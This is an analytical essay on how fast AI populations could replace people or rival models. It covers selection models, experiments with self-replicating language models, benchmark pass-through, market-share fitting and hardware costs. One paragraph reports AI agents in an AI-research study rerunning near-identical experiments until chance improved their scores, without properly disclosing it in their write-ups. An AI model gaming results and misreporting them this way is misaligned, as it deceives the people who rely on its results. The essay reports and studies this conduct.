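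Shortening the cycle to one hour also changes the conditions being modelled. Lo and Zhao note that the shock probability and the cost of helping are quantities per cycle, and that their bound on the aligned share depends on how an AI generation is defined. In a related example, they use a shock probability of 5% per cycle, which means a failure hits all instances about once a decade if cycles last six months, but every 20 hours if they last one hour. A self-directed instance in these simulations also leaves 1.5 successors in a normal cycle, so one-hour cycles would multiply the population about 17,000-fold in a day without shocks. A modeller who rescales all these values to keep the same events per year again gets a timescale of centuries.

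Assuming a very short AI generation can also make a forecast too reassuring. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao ask whether people would keep the ability to manage without AI, which is a disadvantage in normal times but essential when AI systems fail. In their example, with a 1% chance of failure per AI generation, selection preserves enough independence for effective control if a human generation spans at least 13 AI generations. With a 0.2% chance, the minimum is 64. If an AI generation lasts one hour, a 25-year human generation spans about 219,000 of them, which easily meets either condition. But the conditions would be met only because those failure rates would then have AI systems breaking down about every four days or every three weeks.

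### Why faster copying need not mean faster evolution

Lo and Zhao's simulation starts with all 101 types present, so selection only has to change their proportions. Exact copying is enough for that, but it creates no variation. New heritable differences have to come from another process, which has its own speed.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) compared several ways a language model could reproduce and tested most of them. The methods differ enormously in the resources they require.

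| How the model reproduces | Cost of a copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file exactly | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writes out a program that trains its offspring | Training a small model | Selection improves it; unselected parts drift |
| Copies its weights with random changes | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaches a new model with its own output | Days of computing | Passes on its program almost exactly, its knowledge only in part |
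| Copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

Most of the experiments used tiny models that reproduce by writing out a program. A secure test environment runs the program, which trains a new network to output the program's own text. The environment then runs the new network's output to produce the next generation, and any errors in that output act as mutations. In three successive generations of the first version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the mutants could reproduce. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. A small change in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

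Selection then improved a model that was deliberately designed to copy itself poorly. In a population of 100, each model received the same amount of computing, used some of it to train itself, and used the rest to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the proportion of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations explain most of the rise, one that made the network slightly larger and one that made it learn faster.

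An earlier population in the same study died out because Hintze had selected for speed. The less a model trained, the more often it became a parent, whether or not its offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population ended in generation 18. Hintze concludes that fitness depends on viable descendants rather than on replication speed. A forecast that uses copying time as the generation time similarly treats replication speed as fitness if it counts every new copy as a future parent, even copies nobody has a use for.

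Reproducing with fewer resources did not improve performance either. One lineage, selected for accurate copying that used few resources, cut the resources it needed per copy more than 20,000-fold but made no progress on a side task. Another lineage had to evolve a controller for a simple game, in which the controller catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The lineage went from a chance-level score to a perfect one in 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor, or about 42 seconds a step. Its program deliberately varied the controller and left the rest of the text mostly intact.

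Copying weights with random changes needs no training, so it should allow many quick generations. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations on the same game. The surviving models improved from 50% correct to only 57–60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and 12 others independently disabled the line of code that changes the weights, so they made exact copies. When Hintze gave unchanged offspring a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations died out. The 5,000 generations without training achieved much less than the 107 steps with training, so one can't infer much about adaptation from the number of generations without also knowing what varies.

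Hintze also tried teaching with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The parent generated text, and a child with random starting weights learned from it. A plain copy of the model takes seconds and loses nothing, whereas producing a child on 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) took about two days on an H200, a data-centre chip, or three on a consumer graphics card. The child learned to reproduce the replicating program but recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on benchmarks. Hintze estimates that a child with two-thirds of its parent's knowledge would need 10 to 16 days of computing. At the slower end, producing 100 of them on a single consumer card would take roughly four and a half years.

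These experiments involve small models and simple tasks, so their speeds do not carry over to leading AI systems, but the difference between copying and evolving does. How much that difference matters depends on the forecast. If an AI can already do people's work, exact copies of it can replace them without further variation. Hendrycks's argument that selection will make AIs more selfish requires variation, so the time it takes to copy an unchanged model is irrelevant to it.

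Much of the variation among public AI models comes from people fine-tuning them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence and languages, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. They infer that mutations are fast and follow common directions, for example from many languages towards English alone. Since they compared descriptions rather than weights, this is only indirect evidence of how quickly the models' abilities change.

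One family in their data, descended from an IBM model, has 147 members across five generations. The original IBM model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tuned models and 13 are versions compressed to run on less hardware. Only two of the 18 have descendants, so counting every release as a parent would badly overestimate how fast this family reproduces. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from differences in how models respond, and it suggests that the Qwen and Gemma families evolve faster than Llama. Anyone with suitable hardware can quickly copy the files of all three, so copying time does not explain the difference.

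### When copying time is the right clock

Copying time is most defensible as the generation time when a company has idle machines, electricity, and work for the machines to do, because then only copying delays the next instance. In the version of the running example where the incumbents stay constant at 99, the newcomers need 13.3 doublings, which would take just over 13 hours if every instance started another one each hour. The real process could be faster, since one stored file can supply many machines at once.

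Copying time sets the growth rate only until the machines are full. Suppose there is room for only 100 newcomers at first, and hardware then doubles once a year. The newcomers reach half of the total in less than seven hours but need another 6.6 years to reach 99%. Copying time correctly describes the first half of the S-curve but accounts for almost none of the total time. It is also reasonable to use copying time when a company replaces one model with another on machines it already runs. Such a replacement can take only hours, but it reflects a single decision, so nobody can extrapolate a growth rate from it.

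The Euler–Lotka equation shows how much quick copying a population needs for copying time to set its growth rate. Suppose each instance leaves 1.2 successors after an hour and another 0.8 after a year. The average age of the parents is almost five months, but the population grows by 20% an hour because the quick successors alone more than replace their parents. If each instance instead leaves 0.9 successors after an hour and 1.1 after a year, the lifetime total is still two, but the population grows only about 11-fold a year. A defender of copying time therefore has to show that quick reproduction averages more than one successor per instance and keeps doing so, even if most instances don't reproduce quickly.

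Heritable differences can also arise much faster than new weights do. A developer can change an AI agent's prompt (its written instructions) in seconds, and every later copy will start with the new version. An agent's code can change almost as easily. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their paper on coexistence, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. It also compares evolution to the search by OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents for a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The agents tried different approaches, shared findings and built on the promising ones. They found the solution in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A training cycle of several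 months is clearly too long to use as the generation time for changes like these.

AI systems may also improve more in each generation than organisms do. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in a press release about his paper with Müller and Szathmáry from HUN-REN, Hungary's public research network. According to the release, AIs could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. This is a reason to expect larger improvements per generation rather than shorter generations. *Embodied artificial evolution* treats the two as separate routes to fast progress, and a modeller should not use evidence for one to justify the other.

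Each generation lasts at least as long as its test, however quick the edits are. Agents can try many variants in parallel, but the benefit grows slowly. In the companion paper's model, the gain in adaptation speed per generation grows at best roughly as twice the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 variants about doubles it. On harder problems, the gain levels off.

Faster search also helps growth only if the test favours the traits that make a system spread. When agents in Lo and Zhao's model select variants by the wrong target, having more variants leads them towards the wrong behaviour sooner. Their scores keep improving, but the shortfall in their actual growth never disappears.

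## Does a higher benchmark score mean faster population growth?

A higher benchmark score does not by itself mean faster growth. A score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, while a selection coefficient, s, is a difference between two growth rates. Suppose model A scores 80% on a test and model B scores 70%. A modeller who sets s = 0.1 because the lead is ten points will predict that A goes from 1% to 99% of the total in 92 generations. But the scores contain no information about time, so they give no basis for treating the ten-point lead as a growth advantage per week, per year or per any other length of generation.

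The size of a lead also depends on how hard the test is. On an easy test B might score 98% and A 99%, and on a hard one B might score 40% and A 60%. In log odds, A's lead is similar on both tests, at 0.70 and 0.81. But if the modeller sets s to the difference in percentage points, the easy test gives an s of 0.01 and a predicted replacement time of 919 generations, while the hard test gives 0.2 and 46 generations.

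Even a real and lasting lead in quality may not produce lasting growth. Economists often describe customers' choices with the logit model, in which tastes vary and the log odds of choosing product A over product B are proportional to A's lead in quality, after allowing for price. A constant lead therefore determines A's market share rather than its growth rate. If a ten-point lead makes customers twice as likely to choose A as B, A's share rises to 67% and stays there. For A to reach 99%, the lead would have to widen to about 66 points. Two companies whose AI models improve at the same rate would keep splitting the market in the same proportions.

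### Laboratory fitness and field fitness

Biologists face a similar problem when they measure fitness under controlled conditions. In *Costs and benefits of cold acclimation in field-released Drosophila*, Kristensen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2008) accustomed some fruit flies to cold and released them outdoors along with ordinary flies. In the coldest releases, only the cold-accustomed flies found food. In warm weather, the ordinary flies were up to 36 times more likely to find it. This disadvantage did not show up in laboratory tests, where the cold-accustomed flies survived heat as well as the others did. Finding food is only one component of fitness, but a modeller who relied on the laboratory results could have wrongly predicted which flies would do better in warm weather.

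The setting matters for AI tools as well. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that gave its staff unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools. Output rose most in codebases the company had started since 2022, and barely at all in its oldest ones.

At least six links connect a benchmark score to a larger population. The pass-through at each link is the fraction of a gain that carries over to the next stage.

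| From | To | Pass-through is low when |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Success on real tasks | Test tasks are tidier than customers' tasks |
| Success on real tasks | Value after checking and correction | People need a long time to find and fix errors |
| Value | Adoption | Customers do not notice the gain or cannot easily switch |
| Adoption | Revenue | Competition pushes prices down |
| Revenue | Compute assigned | The owner spends the money on something else |
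| Compute assigned | Share of the population | Each instance of the better model needs more compute |

The overall pass-through is the product of the pass-throughs of the six links. If each link preserves three quarters of the gain, less than a fifth remains, before any loss from coordinating many copies. Because s is a difference between logarithms, it is safest to measure the gains in logarithms too. This matters little for small gains, but a good deal for the large ones that studies of AI often report.

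### Success on real tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as floor plans, advertisements and web apps. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

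The center also tried automated grading, which it had tuned to match the human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the automated grades were far too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 received 18.8% instead of 8.3%. Opus 4.8 succeeds 2.5 times as often as the earlier models did on average by human judgement, but about six times as often by automated grading. On a logarithmic scale, its lead by human judgement is about half its lead by automated grading.

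The error is in the opposite direction for the two newer models. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 5% in the automated grades and by 33% in the human ones. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were so few successes, but the example shows that pass-through can be greater than one. Automated grading ranked the models almost correctly, so a modeller could still use it to judge which one is ahead, but not by how much.

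A success rate on one set of real tasks may not carry over to another. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI evaluation organisation METR, randomly assigned people to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 succeeded 3.8 times as often as Opus 4.6, so a modeller who used that ratio to predict the speed-up would have overestimated it by a factor of two. The comparison is loose, because the index covers many kinds of work and Fable 5 had better supporting software there, while the pilot covered a single task.

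### What remains after checking and correction

Benchmarks of AI research mostly use narrow tasks with easily verifiable results, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 the more open task of inventing a technique for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Owen and Bye compared the results with those of a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

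On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the parts within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and neither write-up properly disclosed this. A company using such an agent would have to pay someone to check every result, including those that turn out to be worthless.

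The cost of checking can determine which model is cheaper. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project by default and $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt used its full budget, an acceptable project would cost $600 with Opus 4.8, which succeeds about once in 12 attempts, and about $950 with Fable 5, which succeeds about once in six. But a person also has to inspect each attempt, and once an inspection costs more than about $60, Fable 5 becomes cheaper per acceptable project. Opus 4.8 would therefore have the advantage only where errors are easy to spot.

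The most detailed measurements of later steps in the chain come from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of automatic code completion and two kinds of coding agent.

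| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI | Share of the log gain in lines of code that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 100% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 48% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 36% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 | 32% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 14% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 9% |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the pass-through from commits to releases is one sixth if calculated in percentages, or about one quarter in logarithms. The pass-through from lines of code to releases is about one eleventh in logarithms. A pass-through figure therefore means little unless the modeller says which two quantities it relates.

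Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Some of the extra code may still have been useful elsewhere, because the marketplaces don't include software that companies write for themselves.

Part of the explanation is that people still have to review code and prepare releases, and faster writing doesn't speed up those steps. METR (2026) gives a formula for this effect in a July analysis of researchers' productivity. If AI makes coding g times as fast, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

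U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-generated output and the human effort that follows it. Their model has several stages, so using their estimate in METR's formula is only an illustration. With β at one half, the formula gives the following results.

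| Speed-up in coding | Increase in total output | Pass-through in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.35-fold | 44% |
| 10-fold | 2.0-fold | 31% |
| 100-fold | 2.4-fold | 19% |
| Unlimited | 2.5-fold | Approaches zero |

Pass-through falls as the speed-up grows, so an estimate from a study of modest speed-ups would be too high for very large ones. The maximum gain in output depends heavily on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI could speed up nine tenths of the work instead of half, the maximum would be about 21-fold. A model that learned to review code as well as write it could therefore raise pass-through sharply, even if its coding score stayed the same.

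At the company that He and colleagues studied, one measure of output, the number of completed pull requests per engineer, had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling it within a year. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that the extra output was not simply bad code.

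But the load on each reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The pull request count measured the increase in speed but not the decline in human scrutiny. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case and treat its results as an upper bound.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared a broader sample of 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all, and found less benefit. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30%. Their effect on finished work, measured by tasks and projects completed, was small and statistically insignificant. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, so at most about two fifths of the 30% gain reached the firms' output. After firms adopted agents, review took longer and more changes needed revision.

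People can also use AI to do additional work that is less valuable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would not have been worth the time before. Measured in logarithms, the pass-through from speed to value is between 31% and 63%. These figures are self-reported, and in an earlier METR study developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

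### From output to revenue and jobs

The later links are harder to measure. None of these software studies measures a gain's effect on the AI company's revenue or on the hardware that revenue pays for. More use raises revenue only if prices don't fall just as fast, and the company may spend the extra money on research or a different model. A better model may also be larger. If it needs three times as much compute per instance, the same hardware runs a third as many instances, so the model's share of the headcount can fall while its share of the work rises.

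Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI could solve 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The log odds of solving a problem rose by 4.0 in that year. A modeller who used this figure as AI's annual growth advantage over people would predict that AI's share of the population would rise from 1% to 99% in 2.3 years.

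Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied American payroll records up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations stayed stable. The fall for young workers is large, but still far slower than one would expect from the benchmark.

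Chen and Stratton found that adopting coding agents had no significant effect on firms' employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8%.

Call centre work should be easier for AI to take over, because much of it consists of conversations that software can in principle handle from start to finish. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls since 2009. The drop from the peak took a little over two and a half years, or about 2% a year, and at that rate employment would take more than 30 years to halve. It may halve sooner, because the most recent quarter had the steepest fall.

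The timing suggests that AI contributed, but Revelio Labs reports only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots. Headcount is also an incomplete measure of replacement. If chatbots answer a growing number of extra calls while people answer as many as before, AI's share of the work rises even though nobody loses a job.

Better AI may increase employment in some places. The economist Emma Harrington told *Fortune* that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software reduces language barriers. Call centres in poorer countries might then take work from those in rich countries. This effect could grow as AI gets better at translation and at helping staff, at least until it can handle most calls alone. In that case, a modeller who assumes that every gain in AI ability reduces the number of human workers would wrongly predict job losses in the poorer countries.

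### Slower growth or a later start

A low pass-through can either slow replacement throughout or only delay it. Suppose a modeller sets the growth advantage s to 0.1 from a benchmark, but only one sixth of the gain survives. If the loss applies in every generation, the true s is 0.0167, and replacement takes six times as long, 551 generations instead of 92.

If the AI population instead grows as predicted, but each instance does only a sixth of the expected useful work, AI's share of the work lags by just 18 generations, for a total of 110.

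The shorter delay is plausible when a company adds instances on a schedule that does not depend on how useful they are. When instances have to earn the money for their successors, usefulness affects the growth rate, and the error can be much larger than sixfold. If each instance earns enough for 1.5 successors per cycle, the population has a log growth rate of 0.41. If checking and correction use up a third of those earnings, each instance can pay for only one successor, so the population stops growing and never replaces a rival population that stays constant.

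When two AI models compete and both lose a third of their earnings to checking, the loss cancels out of the ratio and s does not change. The same pass-through can therefore stop AIs from replacing people without slowing the replacement of one AI by another. Checking changes s between two models only if they lose different fractions, for example because the better model's mistakes are rarer but harder to find.

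A single improvement raises output once, but a series of improvements can amount to growth. Demirer and colleagues measured gains from several types of tool released over about four years. Spread evenly over that time, the log gain was 0.26 a year for commits and 0.07 for releases. If new tools keep arriving at the same pace and pass-through stays the same, a forecast of output growth based on commits will be about four times too fast.

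### Estimating the advantage from market shares

Modellers who have data on the newcomer's share over time can avoid multiplying six uncertain numbers. Under the replacement rule, the log odds of that share rise in a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two growth rates. John Fisher and Robert Pry introduced this method for new technologies in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971). They fitted the logistic curve to 17 cases in which a new product or process displaced an old one. In their fits, detergent took less than ten years to go from 10% to 90% of the American market as it replaced soap, while margarine took more than 50 years to do the same as it replaced butter.

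The modeller calculates ln(p/(1 − p)) for the share p at each date, plots the results against time and fits a straight line. With only two dates, the estimate is

advantage = [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] ÷ (t₂ − t₁).

The result is in calendar time and includes the effects of price, habit, marketing and everything else that influences which product people use.

For example, the company in He and colleagues' study labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. Their share rose from near zero before the June 2025 announcement to about 90% in April 2026. If the share was 1% in June, the log odds rose by 6.8 in ten months, or 0.68 a month. At that rate, going from 1% to 99% takes between 13 and 14 months. However, this result is sensitive to the starting share, which is hard to measure when it is small. A starting share of 0.1% would give 10 months, and 3% would give 16.

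This replacement is fast, but it is only a change in how one company writes code. The people who submit the AI-written changes still work there. The company had also set a public target, paid for the tools and encouraged everyone to use them, so the slope partly reflects its own decisions. The share rose most steeply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so a straight line fitted to the earlier months would have predicted slower replacement.

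Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology has captured a few per cent of a market, it will go on to capture all of it. But in the logit model, a product with a constant lead levels off below 100%. The two patterns are hard to distinguish in early data, because A's share may at first rise as quickly on its way to 67% as on its way to 99%. The slope will fall only as A approaches its limit. A modeller should therefore check whether the latest points fall below the line before extending it.

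The slope also depends on what the modeller treats as competitors. An AI company that moves all its customers to a new model produces a very steep slope, even if it wins no customers from its rivals. To predict competition between companies, the modeller needs the combined share of each company's models.

### When benchmarks understate the advantage

Most of the evidence so far suggests that benchmark leads exaggerate growth advantages. But a benchmark measures only one of the reasons people choose a model. If two models have the same score and one costs half as much, answers twice as fast or comes with software that a company already uses, that model can grow faster. The pass-through from score to growth is then undefined, because the difference in score is zero.

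Experiments can also miss part of AI's benefit. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, which METR (2026) described in February, 57 developers did more than 800 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

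METR believes these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from joining. A developer's refusal to work without AI is direct evidence of adoption, which is more closely related to population growth than speed is, though it shows little about how much faster the work gets.

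Reliability thresholds can turn a small lead in accuracy into a very large advantage. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole job 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 90% of the time. A customer who needs nine jobs in ten to succeed will not use the weaker model and may use the stronger one for everything, in which case a lead of nine points per step decides the entire market.

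Large improvements in benchmark scores may not increase adoption if models still fall short of employers' requirements. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. If many employers have similar standards, adoption could stay low through several releases and then rise abruptly when one model meets them. Past trends in market share would then be no better than benchmark scores at predicting the rise.

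## What changes when every copy has to pay for its computing power?

Every instance runs on hardware, so an AI population can grow only as fast as someone buys machines for it or frees existing ones. Suppose an instance earns v dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run, and the hardware for one more instance costs k dollars. If the owner spends the whole surplus on hardware, N instances pay for N(v − c)/k new ones each hour, and the population's growth rate is

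r = (v − c) ÷ k.

The population grows at this rate or at the rate set by copying, whichever is slower. As k approaches zero, r rises without limit, and only copying time limits growth. A model that leaves out the price of hardware can therefore predict replacement within hours.

Owners may invest more or less than their surplus. If they invest f dollars for each dollar of surplus, the growth rate is f(v − c)/k. The multiplier f is below one for a company that pays dividends, and above one for a company that borrows to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that borrowing matters now. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Current earnings therefore don't strictly limit growth, at least while investors expect larger profits later. The calculations below set f to one.

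### One case with current prices

To use the formula, a modeller needs the price of a model's work and how much hardware that model requires. Kimi K2.6 is a convenient example because anyone can download it and measure its hardware needs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running this model can produce about 400,000 tokens a second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If each instance writes 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed the estimate allows, one rack runs about 11,400 instances.

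The same analysis finds that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, at $12 per million. It buys only about 5 million from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic doesn't publish how much hardware that model needs. An instance that writes and sells 126,000 tokens an hour at Kimi's price earns $1.51 in that hour.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, so each H100-equivalent costs about $50,000, including the building. A GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At the same price per unit of computing power, a rack of GB200s costs $9 million, and the hardware for one instance costs about $790.

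That price is for adding one instance to a busy rack, and the first instance costs far more. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes and a GB200 chip holds about 186, so a single instance needs at least three chips, or $375,000 of hardware. Later instances are cheap because they share the weights, which the rack can read once to generate the next token for thousands of instances.

Running costs are small by comparison. The New Carlisle site has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At an assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for one instance costs a quarter of a cent an hour. Writing off the hardware over five years adds 1.8 cents, so c is about 2 cents an hour. This excludes staff and model development.

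With these values, r is 0.0019 an hour. Each instance pays for another in 22 days, and the population doubles every 15 days. If the number of incumbents stays constant, the newcomers go from 1% to 99% of the total in 6.6 months. If k is zero and copying takes an hour, the same change takes 13 hours. Copying would take longer than paying for the hardware only if the hardware for an instance cost about $2.15 or less.

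The 13-hour prediction also implies an enormous amount of hardware. If the incumbents are the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, the AI population has to grow from 1 million instances to 9.9 billion. At $790 each, those instances need $7.8 trillion of hardware, or about 870,000 racks. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks combined.

Even 6.6 months is much too fast, because that figure depends on customers buying every token at list price and new hardware arriving as soon as someone pays for it. When Li and Bye (2026) estimate the industry's potential revenue in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, they assume that only 20% of compute serves paying customers. If the same is true here, earnings per instance fall to 30 cents an hour and the population doubles every 81 days.

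Delivery times matter at least as much, because a wait before every addition slows growth throughout. If hardware takes a time τ to arrive, the smaller population of τ ago paid for today's additions, and the growth rate solves

r = [(v − c) ÷ k] × e^(−rτ).

| Case | Growth per year | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Free hardware, one-hour copying | Doubles every hour | 13 hours |
| All tokens sold, immediate delivery | 16 million-fold | 6.6 months |
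| All tokens sold, one-year wait | 8-fold | 4.4 years |
| 20% of capacity sold, immediate delivery | 23-fold | 2.9 years |
| 20% of capacity sold, one-year wait | 2.9-fold | 8.6 years |

A one-year wait cuts growth from 16 million-fold to 8-fold a year, even if prices stay the same. The wait matters most when hardware pays for itself quickly, because the owner could otherwise reinvest the earnings many times during the year.

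### Growth lowers the price of AI work

The formula treats v as a constant, but a rapidly growing AI population would flood the market with its own product. The economist Robin Hanson built this effect into an early model of growth with machine workers. In the simplest version that Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes, a machine worker can do any job that a person can, but each one costs the current price of a computer, P. The economy divides its output Y as follows:

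Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′).

C is consumption. K′, M′ and U′ are the rates at which the economy adds ordinary capital, ordinary computers and machine workers. Each new machine worker therefore uses output that people could have consumed or invested elsewhere.

Investors in this model buy a machine worker only if its yearly earnings are at least its price, P, times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. Falling prices raise the required return because an investor who waits can buy the same machine for less. If machines earn more than this, investors buy more, and the extra labour drives wages down until the excess return disappears.

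This return is far below the one in the worked case. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. With an interest rate of 10%, a machine has to earn about 45% of its price each year. For $790 of hardware, that is 4 cents an hour. The list price of $1.51 an hour is more than 30 times as high, so a modeller shouldn't expect that price to last if the number of instances grows a lot. Lo and Zhao's model leaves out this fall in earnings.

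Prices for AI work are falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Falling prices slow growth only if v falls faster than k. If a more efficient model halves both the price of an hour's work and the cost of the hardware behind it, r hardly changes. If competition cuts the price while hardware needs stay the same, growth slows, and it stops once v reaches c. In the worked case, the price could fall about 74-fold before growth stopped, which would take about two years at 9-fold a year.

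In Hanson's main example, output grows by 4.3% a year in an economy without machine workers and by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months, in one with them. Wages fall along with computer prices, so the combined number of people and machines has to grow faster than output, rising about 2.2-fold a year. If that rate applies from the start, machines go from 1% to 99% of the workforce in just under six years.

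Total labour grows smoothly, and machines supply almost all of the growth, so their share of the workforce reaches half in less than a year and takes another five years to reach 99%. This path differs from the usual S-curve. Human labour grows by 1.5% a year throughout, so people become a smaller share of the workforce without the number of people at work falling.

Hanson also assumes that producers can make any number of computers instantly and that computers never wear out. Even with these generous assumptions, the replacement takes years because the economy has to produce the machines out of its own output. But the speed is sensitive to other assumptions. In Hanson's example, if people keep some jobs that machines can't do, worth 5% of output, output doubles every 27 months instead of 18. If labour and capital each add a fifth more to output than Hanson first assumed, output doubles in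 less than six months.

### How fast the world's hardware is growing

A single company can order more chips whenever it has the money, but chip factories limit how many the whole AI industry can get. Growth in the world's computing capacity therefore gives a better bound on how fast AI can replace people than one company's prices do.

The AI instances most likely to take over people's work are agents, which work through long tasks on their own. Capacity to run them rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while computing capacity measured by raw speed grew only 2.6-fold. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically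 significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Agent capacity can grow faster than computing speed because writing text depends heavily on memory speed. A model reads its input all at once, which mostly takes calculation, but writes its output one step at a time. At each step the chips have to fetch the weights again, along with the stored record of everything read and written so far. This fetching usually limits how fast the model can write, and long tasks slow it further because the record keeps growing. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing speed 3.4-fold. It expected the slower of the two to limit growth in the long run.

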